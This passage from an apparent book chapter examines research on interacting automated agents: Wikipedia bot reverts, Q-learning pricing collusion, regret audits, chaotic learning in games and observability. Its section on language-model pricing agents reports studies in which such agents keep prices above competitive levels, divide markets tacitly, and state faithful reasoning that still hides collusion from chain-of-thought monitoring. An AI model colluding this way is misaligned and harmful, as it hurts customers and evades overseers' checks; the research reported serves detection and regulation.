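The hyphenated page ended with the same text it began with, so the hashes match and DarknessBot counts as having reverted Xqbot. But both bots were running the same publicly available code, and either could have made either repair. Within minutes, DarknessBot made 24 more such edits to fix other redirects to the same article. The only people who might have disagreed were the editors who renamed the article, and they may have been following a style manual that had changed in between.

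### Sorting half a million reverts

Geiger and Halfaker built a new data set of 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, 561,936 of them in articles, covering seven language editions up to the end of 2016. The median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days, which is slow for an edit war. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that article. Tsvetkova and colleagues reported higher reciprocity, probably in part because they pooled articles and focused on pairs with more than five reverts.

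Neither measurement shows what a bot was doing, so the two researchers read individual cases from the extremes and the middle of the data. In many cases, the bots were doing two halves of one job. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes the notice when the lock expires. The largest apparent attack was by Addbot, which reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots to English Wikipedia in March 2013. Those bots had spent years maintaining the links in each article to its versions in other languages. The links had since moved to a central database called Wikidata, and Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had obtained approval to delete the old ones from the articles.

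They could not read hundreds of thousands of cases this way, so they extended their reading with software, in a cycle:

1. They took a type of case they already understood and wrote a text pattern to match the edit summaries that bots leave for that work.
2. They labelled every revert that matched.
3. They inspected the actual changes in a random sample of the matches, and tightened the pattern if it had caught other kinds of edit.
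4. They searched the unlabelled reverts for another type and repeated the process.

This produced more than 60 patterns. Repairs to double redirects and to links between language editions accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. Known conflicts, unlabelled reverts and reverts whose summaries contained the word "revert" together made up 3.5 per cent, so Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4 per cent were real conflicts. For a narrower estimate, they kept only those of these reverts that came within 180 days and involved a pair of bots with more than one revert on the same page, which left 3,007, or about 0.5 per cent.

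The narrower estimate counts slow or unanswered reverts as harmless, so it would miss a single case of one bot wrongly deleting another's work. Both estimates also rely on edit summaries, which programmers write in advance. In July 2016, a bug caused Cyberbot II to delete parts of references while its summaries still described the edits as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT kept repairing the references, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Geiger and Halfaker labelled this conflict by the bots' names, but a similar fault in a less conspicuous bot could have been mistaken for maintenance.

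The two researchers also knew some editions of Wikipedia better than others. They linked 1,732 reverts in the narrower estimate to particular conflicts, and 1,722 of those were on English Wikipedia, where both had done most of their editing. Other editions may have had fewer conflicts, or, as the researchers acknowledge, they may not have recognised them.

About two-fifths of the English article reverts in their data are from 2013, the year of the move to Wikidata and after the period Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. The 95.8 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to the earlier period, when conflicts may have been more common. But Tsvetkova and colleagues reported that most of the disagreement in their own data was between bots working on links between languages, so much of that was probably maintenance too.

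### Why complete records misled skilled analysts

Geiger and Halfaker interpreted cases using trace ethnography. Ethnographers learn how a community works by spending time in it, and trace ethnographers also learn to interpret the community's logs as its members do. Both men had been Wikipedia volunteers for more than ten years, writing articles, hunting vandals and helping to develop bots. Starting from the identification number of a single revert, they could look up what had changed, what else the two bots had been doing, the bots' requests for approval, any complaints on discussion pages, and the site rules in force that day. They checked each other's interpretations and sometimes asked other Wikipedians.

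In the redirect case, the history of the hyphenated page shows one bot changing a line and another changing it back. The explanation is in the log of a different page, the article that people kept renaming. Wikipedia had kept both records, but the data set that Tsvetkova and colleagues extracted recorded only who had reverted whom, when and on which article. Someone had to know that renaming an article sets off repairs on other pages before they would think to check the renaming log.

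Counting reverts was a reasonable way to measure conflict, since earlier researchers had found that revert counts agreed fairly well with conflicts that Wikipedians labelled by hand. But those conflicts were between people. Halfaker complained in *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), a research newsletter, that Tsvetkova and colleagues had not checked whether reverts meant the same thing between bots. Reading a few dozen reverts between bots would probably have been enough to raise that doubt.

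### What revert counts are good for

Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits, as *Even good bots fight* describes. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed, although neither operator cared which form the links took. Mathbot also linked to redirects, which led to a dispute between people that took two months and 17,500 words to settle.

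Geiger and Halfaker add that Wikipedians had already found and resolved every conflict the two researchers examined. This is reassuring about the conflicts people noticed, but an unnoticed one would have left no discussion to read, so the researchers would have found it harder to recognise.

Tsvetkova and colleagues were also partly right about inefficiency. Before Wikidata, when one article was renamed, bots might have to update links in every other language edition, then update them again if somebody reversed the change. The work was useful and authorised, but Wikidata's central database later made most of it unnecessary. Counting reverts can reveal such duplicated effort in 13 languages without anyone having to read those languages. The researchers themselves said that the disagreements were a small share of bots' activity and had probably ended with the move to Wikidata.

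The two sides differ more over supervision. In the review, Halfaker quotes Taha Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, as telling a news agency that the conflicts were mainly caused by a lack of central supervision. Halfaker objects that Yasseri overlooked the groups that approve bots. But approval did not prevent every clash. In 2009 an administrator set one approved bot, Cydebot, to use a new name for a category of video games, but did not update the page that guided another, RussBot. The two bots moved articles back and forth between the old and new categories until RussBot's operator, who was watching the bot closely, corrected the page.

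Yasseri has kept much of the original interpretation. In *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), he still treats reverts as a straightforward sign of negative interactions between editors, and writes that bots can contribute to persistent conflicts with people and other machines. But *Human-machine social systems*, which he and Tsvetkova wrote with two colleagues, lists Wikipedia's editors as an example of coordination and cooperation.

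### What the closer reading depended on

Geiger and Halfaker could explain what the bots were doing because operators had described each task in advance and were available to answer questions. They also had years of experience that most analysts lack. These conditions are uncommon. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, operators are hidden. When agents produce too many messages for people to read, investigators have turned to AI analysts. Long involvement can also bias an analyst's interpretation. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and both researchers had helped build the kind of tools they were defending. They published their code, data and samples of labelled edits so that others could check them.

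The correction was also slow. The replication appeared in November 2017, nine months after the original paper, and by June Halfaker already thought it was too late to change the story in the popular press. A misreading of a collapsing market would need to be corrected much sooner than a misreading of Wikipedia's redirects.

People with less experience can do some of this work once experts have shown them what to look for. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 paper by two undergraduates, Newcomb and Mangane, used Geiger and Halfaker's findings as a guide to examine four bots' edits from the first three weeks of January 2019. They found no conflict between bots in their small samples. People had often reverted AnomieBOT, for instance, but 93 per cent of those reverts in articles also removed a human editor's work, so the bot had usually tidied up one person's edit before another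 person deleted it.

RonBot, by contrast, made a burst of edits on 7 January, many of which marked footballers as having no declared position although their articles already gave one. Editors began reverting the edits and asked for a block on the bot. These reverts were a useful warning because people who knew the subject had looked at the edits and could tell what was wrong. The operator appears to have started repairs two or three days later.

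## Pricing algorithms and the question of whether they collude

Programs set many of the prices in online shops and at petrol stations. If two competitors' prices stay high, the programs may be colluding, the sellers may have high costs, or the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Outsiders have less evidence here than researchers had on Wikipedia, where bots leave edit summaries and their operators answer questions. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so outsiders often have only the prices.

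*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, under which high prices count only if firms sustain them through a scheme of rewards and punishments. Each firm avoids undercutting the others because it would lose more from their retaliation than it would gain. Firms can do this without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. US courts now generally require evidence of an express agreement, partly because they cannot know what sellers are thinking, according to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024). Pricing programs that learned to collude by trial and error would have made no such agreement.

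### A simulated market with two learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues built a market in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a given period by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93. In each period, both sellers choose from the same 15 prices, which run from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

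Each seller's program used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from trial and error. The program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for each pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the previous period, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge now. Each cell estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for slightly less. After every period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

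new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit matters. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best estimate in the row for the prices just charged is 5.20. The term in brackets is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20, or 5.24, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

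The program normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to learn. At first all its choices are random, and after a million periods only about 2 per cent are. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took between 400,000 and several million periods. The programs had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate.

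To measure the outcome, the researchers calculated a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means the sellers earn no more than they would under competition, and a Δ of 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly would. For every thousand potential customers in this market, each seller earns 222.9 at the competitive price and 337.5 at the monopoly price. If both charge 1.78, each earns 323.0, so Δ is (323.0 − 222.9) / (337.5 − 222.9), or about 0.87. The average Δ over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment was 0.85. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

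### Forcing one seller to cut its price

A price of 1.78 doesn't by itself show collusion. If each unit cost about 1.35 to make instead of 1, 1.78 would be the competitive price in the same market. Two programs that had not learned that undercutting raises profit could also have settled there. A seller that drops its price from 1.78 to about 1.60 raises its profit per thousand customers from 323 to 355 as long as the other stays at 1.78. But once the programs have settled, neither undercuts the other, so the price record doesn't show how either would respond to a cut.

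To test how the programs would respond to a price cut, Calvano and colleagues waited until they had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and then let it follow its own strategy again. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back to their old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. The other seller's price fell by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller that undercut lost more during the price war than it had gained from the cut.

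After a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period. The researchers argue that punishment would produce this further drop, but a drift back to the system's resting point would not. They also tested sellers for whom punishment should be useless. A seller that gives little weight to future profit has little reason to avoid retaliation, and Δ dropped to 0.16 when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish price cuts, and their profit gains were also modest.

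This method, deliberate perturbation, means changing one thing in a running system to see how the rest responds. It can reveal behaviour that never occurs in ordinary operation, but it requires someone who can intervene and repeat the trial. Nobody could do that with the crash of 2010. A competition authority usually can't force a shop to cut its prices, but Calvano and colleagues suggest that it could demand the programs and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. Hartline and colleagues doubt that such tests would be reliable, because a pricing program may accept too many kinds of input for testers to try even a small share of them, and a seller could hide the collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

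The authority would also have to test each program with the competitor it had learned alongside. When Calvano and colleagues separated the trained pairs and gave each program a new opponent, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent before further learning partly restored it. A program that had colluded for months with one competitor could therefore show little sign of collusion when tested against another.

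### Punishment or poor learning

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed in 2023 that collusive-looking outcomes can result from imperfect exploration. Random choices become rare as training goes on, so a program may stop experimenting before it has learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues examined the Q-learning programs in 2022 and concluded that the simulations did not give sufficient evidence of systematic collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) that den Boer and colleagues also showed that the same sequence of price cut, response and recovery can come from strategies that are not punishment schemes.

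Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper on genuine and spurious collusion. According to its abstract, critics had studied programs that explore mechanically, but programs that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. The abstract names the critics as John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, so the reply doesn't settle the objection from den Boer's group, which concerned the original programs.

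Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in a market with the same costs, customers and prices. They reproduced the response to a forced price cut, then switched off learning and ran other tests. When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which would help its competitor, the competitor still lowered its price in 960 of the pairs. They also started each pair from all 225 combinations of prices, and 914 pairs always ended at the same prices or the same repeating cycle. Finally, they matched each program with a scripted opponent that kept its price high until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Of the 2,048 programs, 77 per cent undercut this opponent within four periods, ending a profitable arrangement.

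Some of these results are compatible with punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, including an increase. Calvano and colleagues had already found that prices returned from every starting point in 92 per cent of their sessions, and interpreted this as cooperation resuming after a price war. The profit calculation is harder to reconcile with punishment, which is supposed to make undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But when a seller could change its price many times, the best possible plan against the other program's fixed strategy raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

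This conflicts with the earlier study, which found that both sellers played a best response to each other in about half of the sessions and reported "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only single departures from the usual strategy, while theirs covered whole plans. The training also differed. When they followed the original rule for ending a session, the possible gain fell to 10.4 per cent, though they tested only five pairs this way. A real competitor would also struggle to find such a plan, because calculating it requires the other program's entire table.

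Customers pay the high price either way, but the remedy may depend on the explanation. If sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation, an authority could look for programs that retaliate. If two programs just happened to settle on high prices together, the authority could disrupt the pairing, for instance by requiring one firm to retrain its program. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave programs new partners and turned learning off, average prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the original study, however, new pairs that kept learning settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, and their profit gains were only somewhat lower than before.

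Poor learning can also raise prices without any reaction to competitors. Suppose a program estimates demand without accounting for competitors' prices. If competitors raise their prices whenever the program does, it will lose few customers and estimate that they hardly respond to price. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "collusion by mistake". *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the price that looks best under it. The programs are not enforcing anything in such a case, and better statistics might be enough to lower prices.

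The Q-learning results may also have little bearing on the software that firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that Q-learning is important in commercial pricing, and cites work in which enough random exploration removed the collusion. The programs also learn slowly. With one price change an hour, a million periods would take about 114 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start rising long before the programs settle and that firms can train them in simulation first. The more advanced algorithms in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) learned collusive prices much faster in some runs. In those runs each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, so the collusion is harder to dismiss as a failure to learn.

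### Evidence from German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the effect of pricing software on German petrol retailing, where it became widely available in 2017. They had station prices but no list of which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it responded to a competitor. According to Hartline and colleagues' summary, prices in markets with two stations rose substantially after both had switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Profit margins did not rise where only one had switched.

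The comparison between one adopter and two makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software only helped a station judge its own customers better, a lone adopter should have benefited. A rise in the wholesale price of petrol would affect stations whether or not they had new software. But the study depends on inferring adoption from changes in a station's pricing habits, which might have another cause, such as a new manager or a new policy at head office.

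The price data also can't show whether the programs had learned to punish undercutting or had just stopped trying lower prices. To find out, someone would have to make a station cut its price unexpectedly, many times and in many places, and compare the responses. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes the German study as evidence of algorithmic collusion, which is reasonable if collusion means high prices that depend on both firms' programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes recent warnings against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion, although it uses "collusion" in that broad sense itself.

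### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without first practicing for a million periods in a particular market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested pricing agents built on language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they noted that earlier algorithms often need long training and may be open to exploitation by competitors, and asked whether modern AI systems without these weaknesses would also reach collusive prices on their own. Their agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of the instructions, which a business owner might think harmless, changed how high the prices went.

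A seller could instruct its pricing algorithm to pursue long-term profit, with no thought of its competitors, and still get higher prices than a seller whose instruction was worded slightly differently. An investigator who obtained the instructions might find nothing in them about collusion, which makes it harder to assign responsibility.

Language models can write out their reasoning before choosing a price, an apparent advantage over a table of 3,375 numbers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this text, called the chain of thought, could reveal collusion. They put nine models in markets with two or three sellers and tested separately whether each model reported its intentions accurately and whether its stated reasoning matched the structure of its decisions. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate but not how it reached its prices.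 The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level in both two-seller and three-seller markets. Lee and Park conclude that reading the chain of thought is not enough by itself, because a model can accurately explain how it chose a price that is not competitive.

Collusion can also take forms that a price comparison would miss. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations from 2024 in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets among themselves without communicating directly. Most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, but real firms have different models, private instructions and different information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion persists despite these differences. If collusion depends on the agents being similar, many firms buying the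 same model from one supplier would be a greater concern than many firms buying pricing software in general.

### Auditing a seller's records

Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit that requires neither the program's code nor an explanation of its motives. It measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others while everything else stayed the same. Formally, for a seller with unit cost *c* over *T* periods:

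regret = the maximum over σ of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ₜ is the price the seller charged in period *t*, and *u*ₜ(*p*) is the profit it would have made at price *p*, which is (*p* − *c*) times the units it would have sold. The replacement rule is σ, such as "whenever you charged £10, charge £8 instead". A competitive seller's regret should approach zero as it learns.

Suppose a seller can charge £8 or £10, and each unit costs it £2:

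| Period | Price charged | Units sold | Profit | Units at the other price | Profit at the other price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | 12 | £96 | 20 | £120 |
| 2 | £10 | 12 | £96 | 18 | £108 |
| 3 | £8 | 10 | £60 | 5 | £40 |

Replacing £10 with £8 would have added £24 in the first period and £12 in the second. Replacing £8 with £10 would have lost £20 in the third period, so the best rule keeps the price at £8 there. The regret is (24 + 12 + 0) / 3, or £12 per period.

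The calculation holds competitors' prices fixed, so it ignores any retaliation. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war therefore has high regret, and so does one that never learned to undercut. The audit can fail both even if the dispute about punishment remains unsettled. For the same reason, a failed audit doesn't prove collusion. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good low-regret pricing algorithms already exist, so they see little harm in banning the others.

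The test compares each price with its own replacement because a weaker test, which compares the seller's prices with the best single price for all periods, would miss some collusion. In the paper's example, one seller can recognise customers who are willing to pay little, so it offers them a low price and charges everyone else the same high price as its competitor. No single price would have earned the seller more, so it passes the weaker test. But it would have earned more by lowering only the high price, and the stronger test detects this.

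In practice nobody observes the last two columns of the table. The auditor estimates them from a record of each price, the resulting sales and the probability the program gave each possible price. If a program has a one in ten chance of charging £8 and sells 20 units when it does, the auditor enters 200 units for that period and zero for periods when it charged something else. Over many periods the average comes to 20. This works only if the program occasionally tries every price, so the audit requires a little random variation in the seller's normal pricing.

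Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) relaxed that requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. For any price a seller never tried, the auditor now assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest while still fitting the records. The seller can still pass if that regret is low, but one that has never tried a lower price is likely to fail.

The main weakness is that an auditor may not know a seller's costs. If the seller in the table had a unit cost of £5, replacing £10 with £8 would have gained nothing in the first period and lost £6 in the second. Its regret would be zero, and an auditor who found a £5 cost plausible would have to pass it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang showed this with simulated Q-learning sellers that charged about 0.60 and 0.65 when the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012,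 which would fail a threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.003, and the seller would pass. They therefore want regulators to investigate which costs are reasonable in each industry. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

Another obstacle is the amount of data the method needs. With ten possible prices up to a maximum of 1, a one per cent chance of trying each, a regret threshold of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula in the 2025 paper requires about 1.7 billion periods. That figure is a worst-case guarantee, and the simulation with Q-learning sellers gave usable estimates after a million periods. Even so, the method suits busy online markets better than a petrol station that changes its price once an hour.

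An auditor with a copy of the program can look for signs of collusion without estimating costs. The method in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) treats each possible combination of prices as a point and draws an arrow from it to the combination that would follow. It measures the shape of this network without using sales data, costs or the prices themselves, and the measures correlate with how collusive the outcome was. This is feasible when there are 225 combinations and the program has stopped learning, but no auditor could draw the whole network for a language model that reads months of sales history before each decision.

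## Predicting learning agents and measuring only part of a system

The simulated pricing programs eventually settled on fixed strategies, so researchers could stop the learning and test the result. But agents that learn from one another can keep changing indefinitely, because each responds to the others' latest behaviour and so changes what the others are learning from. Physicists and game theorists have worked out when this happens in some simple models, and the same mathematics implies a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. Control engineers have studied the related problem of how much of a system's present state a person can work out by measuring only part of it.

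### When learning settles and when it becomes chaotic

Children soon learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but nobody knows what perfect play would be in chess, which has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011; journal version 2013), Galla and Farmer asked whether two players who learn from experience will reach a stable way of playing a complicated game. They gave each player 50 possible moves and a payoff table filled with random numbers. The tables stayed fixed, so any continuing change in play came from the learning.

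Each player keeps a score, called an attraction, for every move and updates it as follows:

new attraction = (1 − α) × old attraction + average payoff of that move against the opponent's current mix of moves

α is the rate of forgetting. At α = 0 the player weighs all past experience equally, and at α = 1 only the latest experience counts. The player chooses each move with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power β × attraction, where β sets how strongly the player favours moves that have done well. If a player has two moves, with attractions of 10 and 12, it picks the better move 73 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time when β is 0.01.

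Galla and Farmer assumed that the players play many rounds between updates, so luck averages out and the process has no randomness. Even so, the players often failed to settle on a fixed mix of moves. In some games they did, but in others their play repeated in a cycle or became chaotic, meaning that it never repeated and tiny differences in the starting point grew exponentially. In one chaotic game, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the player used the move often.

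The outcome depended mainly on the players' memory and on how far their interests conflicted. Play usually settled when memories were short and one player's gain was the other's loss, but usually not when memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated. For small α and β, only the ratio α/β matters, and chaos is more likely when it is low. Economists' experiments with people suggest a ratio of about 0.03, which could put human learning in the chaotic range. But those experiments used games with few moves, so Galla and Farmer warn against applying the figure directly to complicated games.

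Watching the players for a while would not always reveal which kind of game they were in, because some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. In the chaotic games, the players' total payoff alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that this pattern may be common to complicated games. The resemblance to markets is not evidence that any particular market is chaotic, because other processes can produce the same pattern.

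### Why more players make chaos more likely

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players. They calculated where the boundary of stable learning lies when each player has a very large number of moves. If payoffs are unrelated, *p* players settle on a single outcome only when α/β is greater than √(*e*(*p* − 1)), where *e* is about 2.718. A player's memory lasts roughly 1/α updates, so at β = 0.01 (in the paper's units for payoffs) the boundary works out as follows:

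| Players | Smallest α/β at which play settles | Longest memory, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 61 |
| 11 | 5.2 | 19 |
| 101 | 16.5 | 6 |

For play to settle, a group of 101 players would therefore have to forget roughly ten times as fast as a pair. Games where gains and losses cancel out also settle less easily in larger groups. Any forgetting at all is enough for play between two players to settle in these games, but with three or more, play remains chaotic over a range of forgetting rates.

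When players' interests partly coincide, long memories cause a different difficulty. Play settles, but at one of several possible resting points, depending on the starting conditions. A forecaster could be sure that play will settle without knowing at which point.

The evidence for large groups is mostly theoretical. A game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate five players only by limiting them to four moves each. The simulations matched the calculated boundary well for two players with 50 moves and less well for five players with four. The researchers attribute the weaker match to the small number of moves, and they found that the match for two players improved as they added moves.

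### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast nearby starting points move apart. A forecaster who begins with a small error in a chaotic system can expect it to grow roughly as follows:

error after time *t* = initial error × *e*^(λ*t*)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Putting that size on the left and solving for *t* gives the forecast horizon:

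*t* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose λ is 0.1 per update, the forecaster knows the probability of each move to within 0.1 percentage points, and an error of 10 points would make the forecast useless. The ratio of the errors is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so the forecast lasts 4.6/λ, or 46 updates. If the forecaster measures 1,000 times more accurately, the ratio becomes 100,000 and the forecast lasts 115 updates. The improvement adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 69 updates. A further thousandfold improvement would add only another 69.

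Those 69 updates last almost ten weeks if the agents learn once a day and just over a minute if they learn once a second. Agents that learn more often can therefore be predictable for less time, even if their learning is no more chaotic.

The formula is an approximation that holds while errors are small, and it assumes that the forecaster has the right equations. A mistake in the equations adds error at every step, and better measurement can't remove it. Unlike a weather forecaster, the owner of a program can sometimes copy its exact state and run the copy with no initial error. That works only if the owner also has everything the agents will receive from outside, such as customers' orders and competitors' prices.

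Someone without the equations can search the records for moments that resemble the present and see what followed. Galla and Farmer note that this can work when the chaos has few dimensions, meaning that a few independent quantities are enough to describe it. Suppose a useful match must be within a tenth of the full range on every dimension. With three dimensions, about 1,000 well-spread records would cover the possibilities, but with 20 dimensions it would take about 10²⁰. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable for this reason, whatever algorithm the players use.

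A pattern prediction, in Hayek's sense, is much easier to make. An observer can estimate whether play will settle without knowing any individual payoff, given how quickly the players forget, how strongly they favour successful moves and how far their interests conflict.

### Games that can imitate almost any smooth system

The random games show what is typical in one family of models. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, asked how complicated learning can become in any game at all. They used replicator dynamics, which corresponds to Galla and Farmer's rule when players never forget. If *x* is the probability of a move, it changes at this rate:

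rate of change of *x* = *x* × (payoff of the move − average payoff)

They considered systems whose smooth equations keep the state within a bounded region. For any such system, any margin of error and any length of time, they proved that some table of payoffs makes the learning follow the system's motion within that margin for that long. The proof has three steps:

1. Approximate the system's equations with polynomials.
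2. Rewrite the polynomials as equations for competing animal populations, in which each species grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the numbers of the others.
3. Add extra variables until those growth rates take a simple form, then convert population sizes into probabilities. The coefficients supply the payoffs.

Their example is Lorenz's weather-inspired system from 1963, a standard case of chaos with only three variables. Its equations are already polynomials, so it doesn't need the approximation. The resulting game has an 11 × 11 table of payoffs, and its probabilities trace Lorenz's butterfly-shaped path.

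Andrade and colleagues conclude that there is almost certainly no general theory of how learning in games behaves, because it would have to cover nearly every smooth system. People may still be able to understand particular games, and the theorem does not show that ordinary markets resemble the Lorenz game, which was specially constructed. The researchers recommend thinking more about how games are designed. For a regulator, that might mean changing fees or how much sellers can see of each other's prices. But a regulator shouldn't aim only for stability, since the simulated pricing programs settled at prices that were bad for customers.

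Chaotic play can also have predictable averages. In the Lorenz game, a player's average regret, measured against the best single choice, approaches zero while daily play stays chaotic. An auditor who measured only average regret would learn almost nothing about whether prices were steady or erratic.

When every player's regret vanishes, the long-run averages approach a set of outcomes called coarse correlated equilibria, in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to a single move. It may therefore be possible to estimate a range for average revenue over a year without being able to forecast any one day, although the range can be wide. An average is less useful to people who can be ruined in an afternoon, such as traders during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

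All these results come from models that leave out much of what real agents do. Random payoffs lack the structure of a market, where a lower price nearly always attracts customers. The learning rules adjust probabilities mechanically, whereas an AI agent built on a language model can read a competitor's announcement and change its plans immediately. The models give good reason not to assume that a large group of learning agents will settle into stable behavior, but they do not give the probability that a particular group will become chaotic.

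### Working out the whole from a part

According to Liu and Barabási's *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2016), predicting a system from its equations requires an accurate map of which parts affect which, a description of how they interact, and precise parameter values. People rarely have all of these. Engineers may have a good map of a communication network but no equations for its traffic, while biochemists may know the reactions in a cell but not their rates. Liu and Barabási add that people can solve many control problems without the full details.

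Observability concerns a narrower problem, in which people know the equations but can measure only some of the variables. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960. A system is observable if a finite record of the measurements, together with any known inputs, determines the system's whole state at the start of the record.

Consider three agents that process documents in sequence. Each day, every agent completes half of its backlog and passes that work to the next agent, and the third agent's completed work leaves the system. No new work arrives. The backlogs, in hours of work, are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃:

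| Day | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 45 |

A supervisor who sees only the last column can recover the first row. On day 1, *x*₃ is half its day 0 value plus half of *x*₂ on day 0, so *x*₂ on day 0 was 2 × 30 − 20, or 40. Likewise, *x*₂ on day 1 was 2 × 45 − 30, or 60. That 60 is half of 40 plus half of *x*₁ on day 0, so *x*₁ on day 0 was 2 × 60 − 40, or 80. A supervisor who sees only the first column gets 80, 40 and 20 whatever the other agents do, because they don't affect the first agent.

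Kalman's rank test generalises this calculation. It represents the system's rules as a matrix *A* and the choice of measurements as a matrix *C*, then stacks the rows of *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on, up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ for a system with *n* variables. Each row shows how one day's reading depends on the starting backlogs. The rank is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of the others. The system is observable if the rank equals *n*.

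| Backlog measured | Rows for days 0, 1 and 2 | Rank | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₃ | (0, 0, 1), (0, ½, ½), (¼, ½, ¼) | 3 | All three backlogs |
| *x*₂ | (0, 1, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, ¼, 0) | 2 | *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
| *x*₁ | (1, 0, 0), (½, 0, 0), (¼, 0, 0) | 1 | *x*₁ only |

The choice of what to measure can therefore matter more than the number of measurements. A supervisor who could install only one alarm would learn most by placing it at the end of this chain, because everything upstream eventually affects that point.

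### Measuring enough for one purpose

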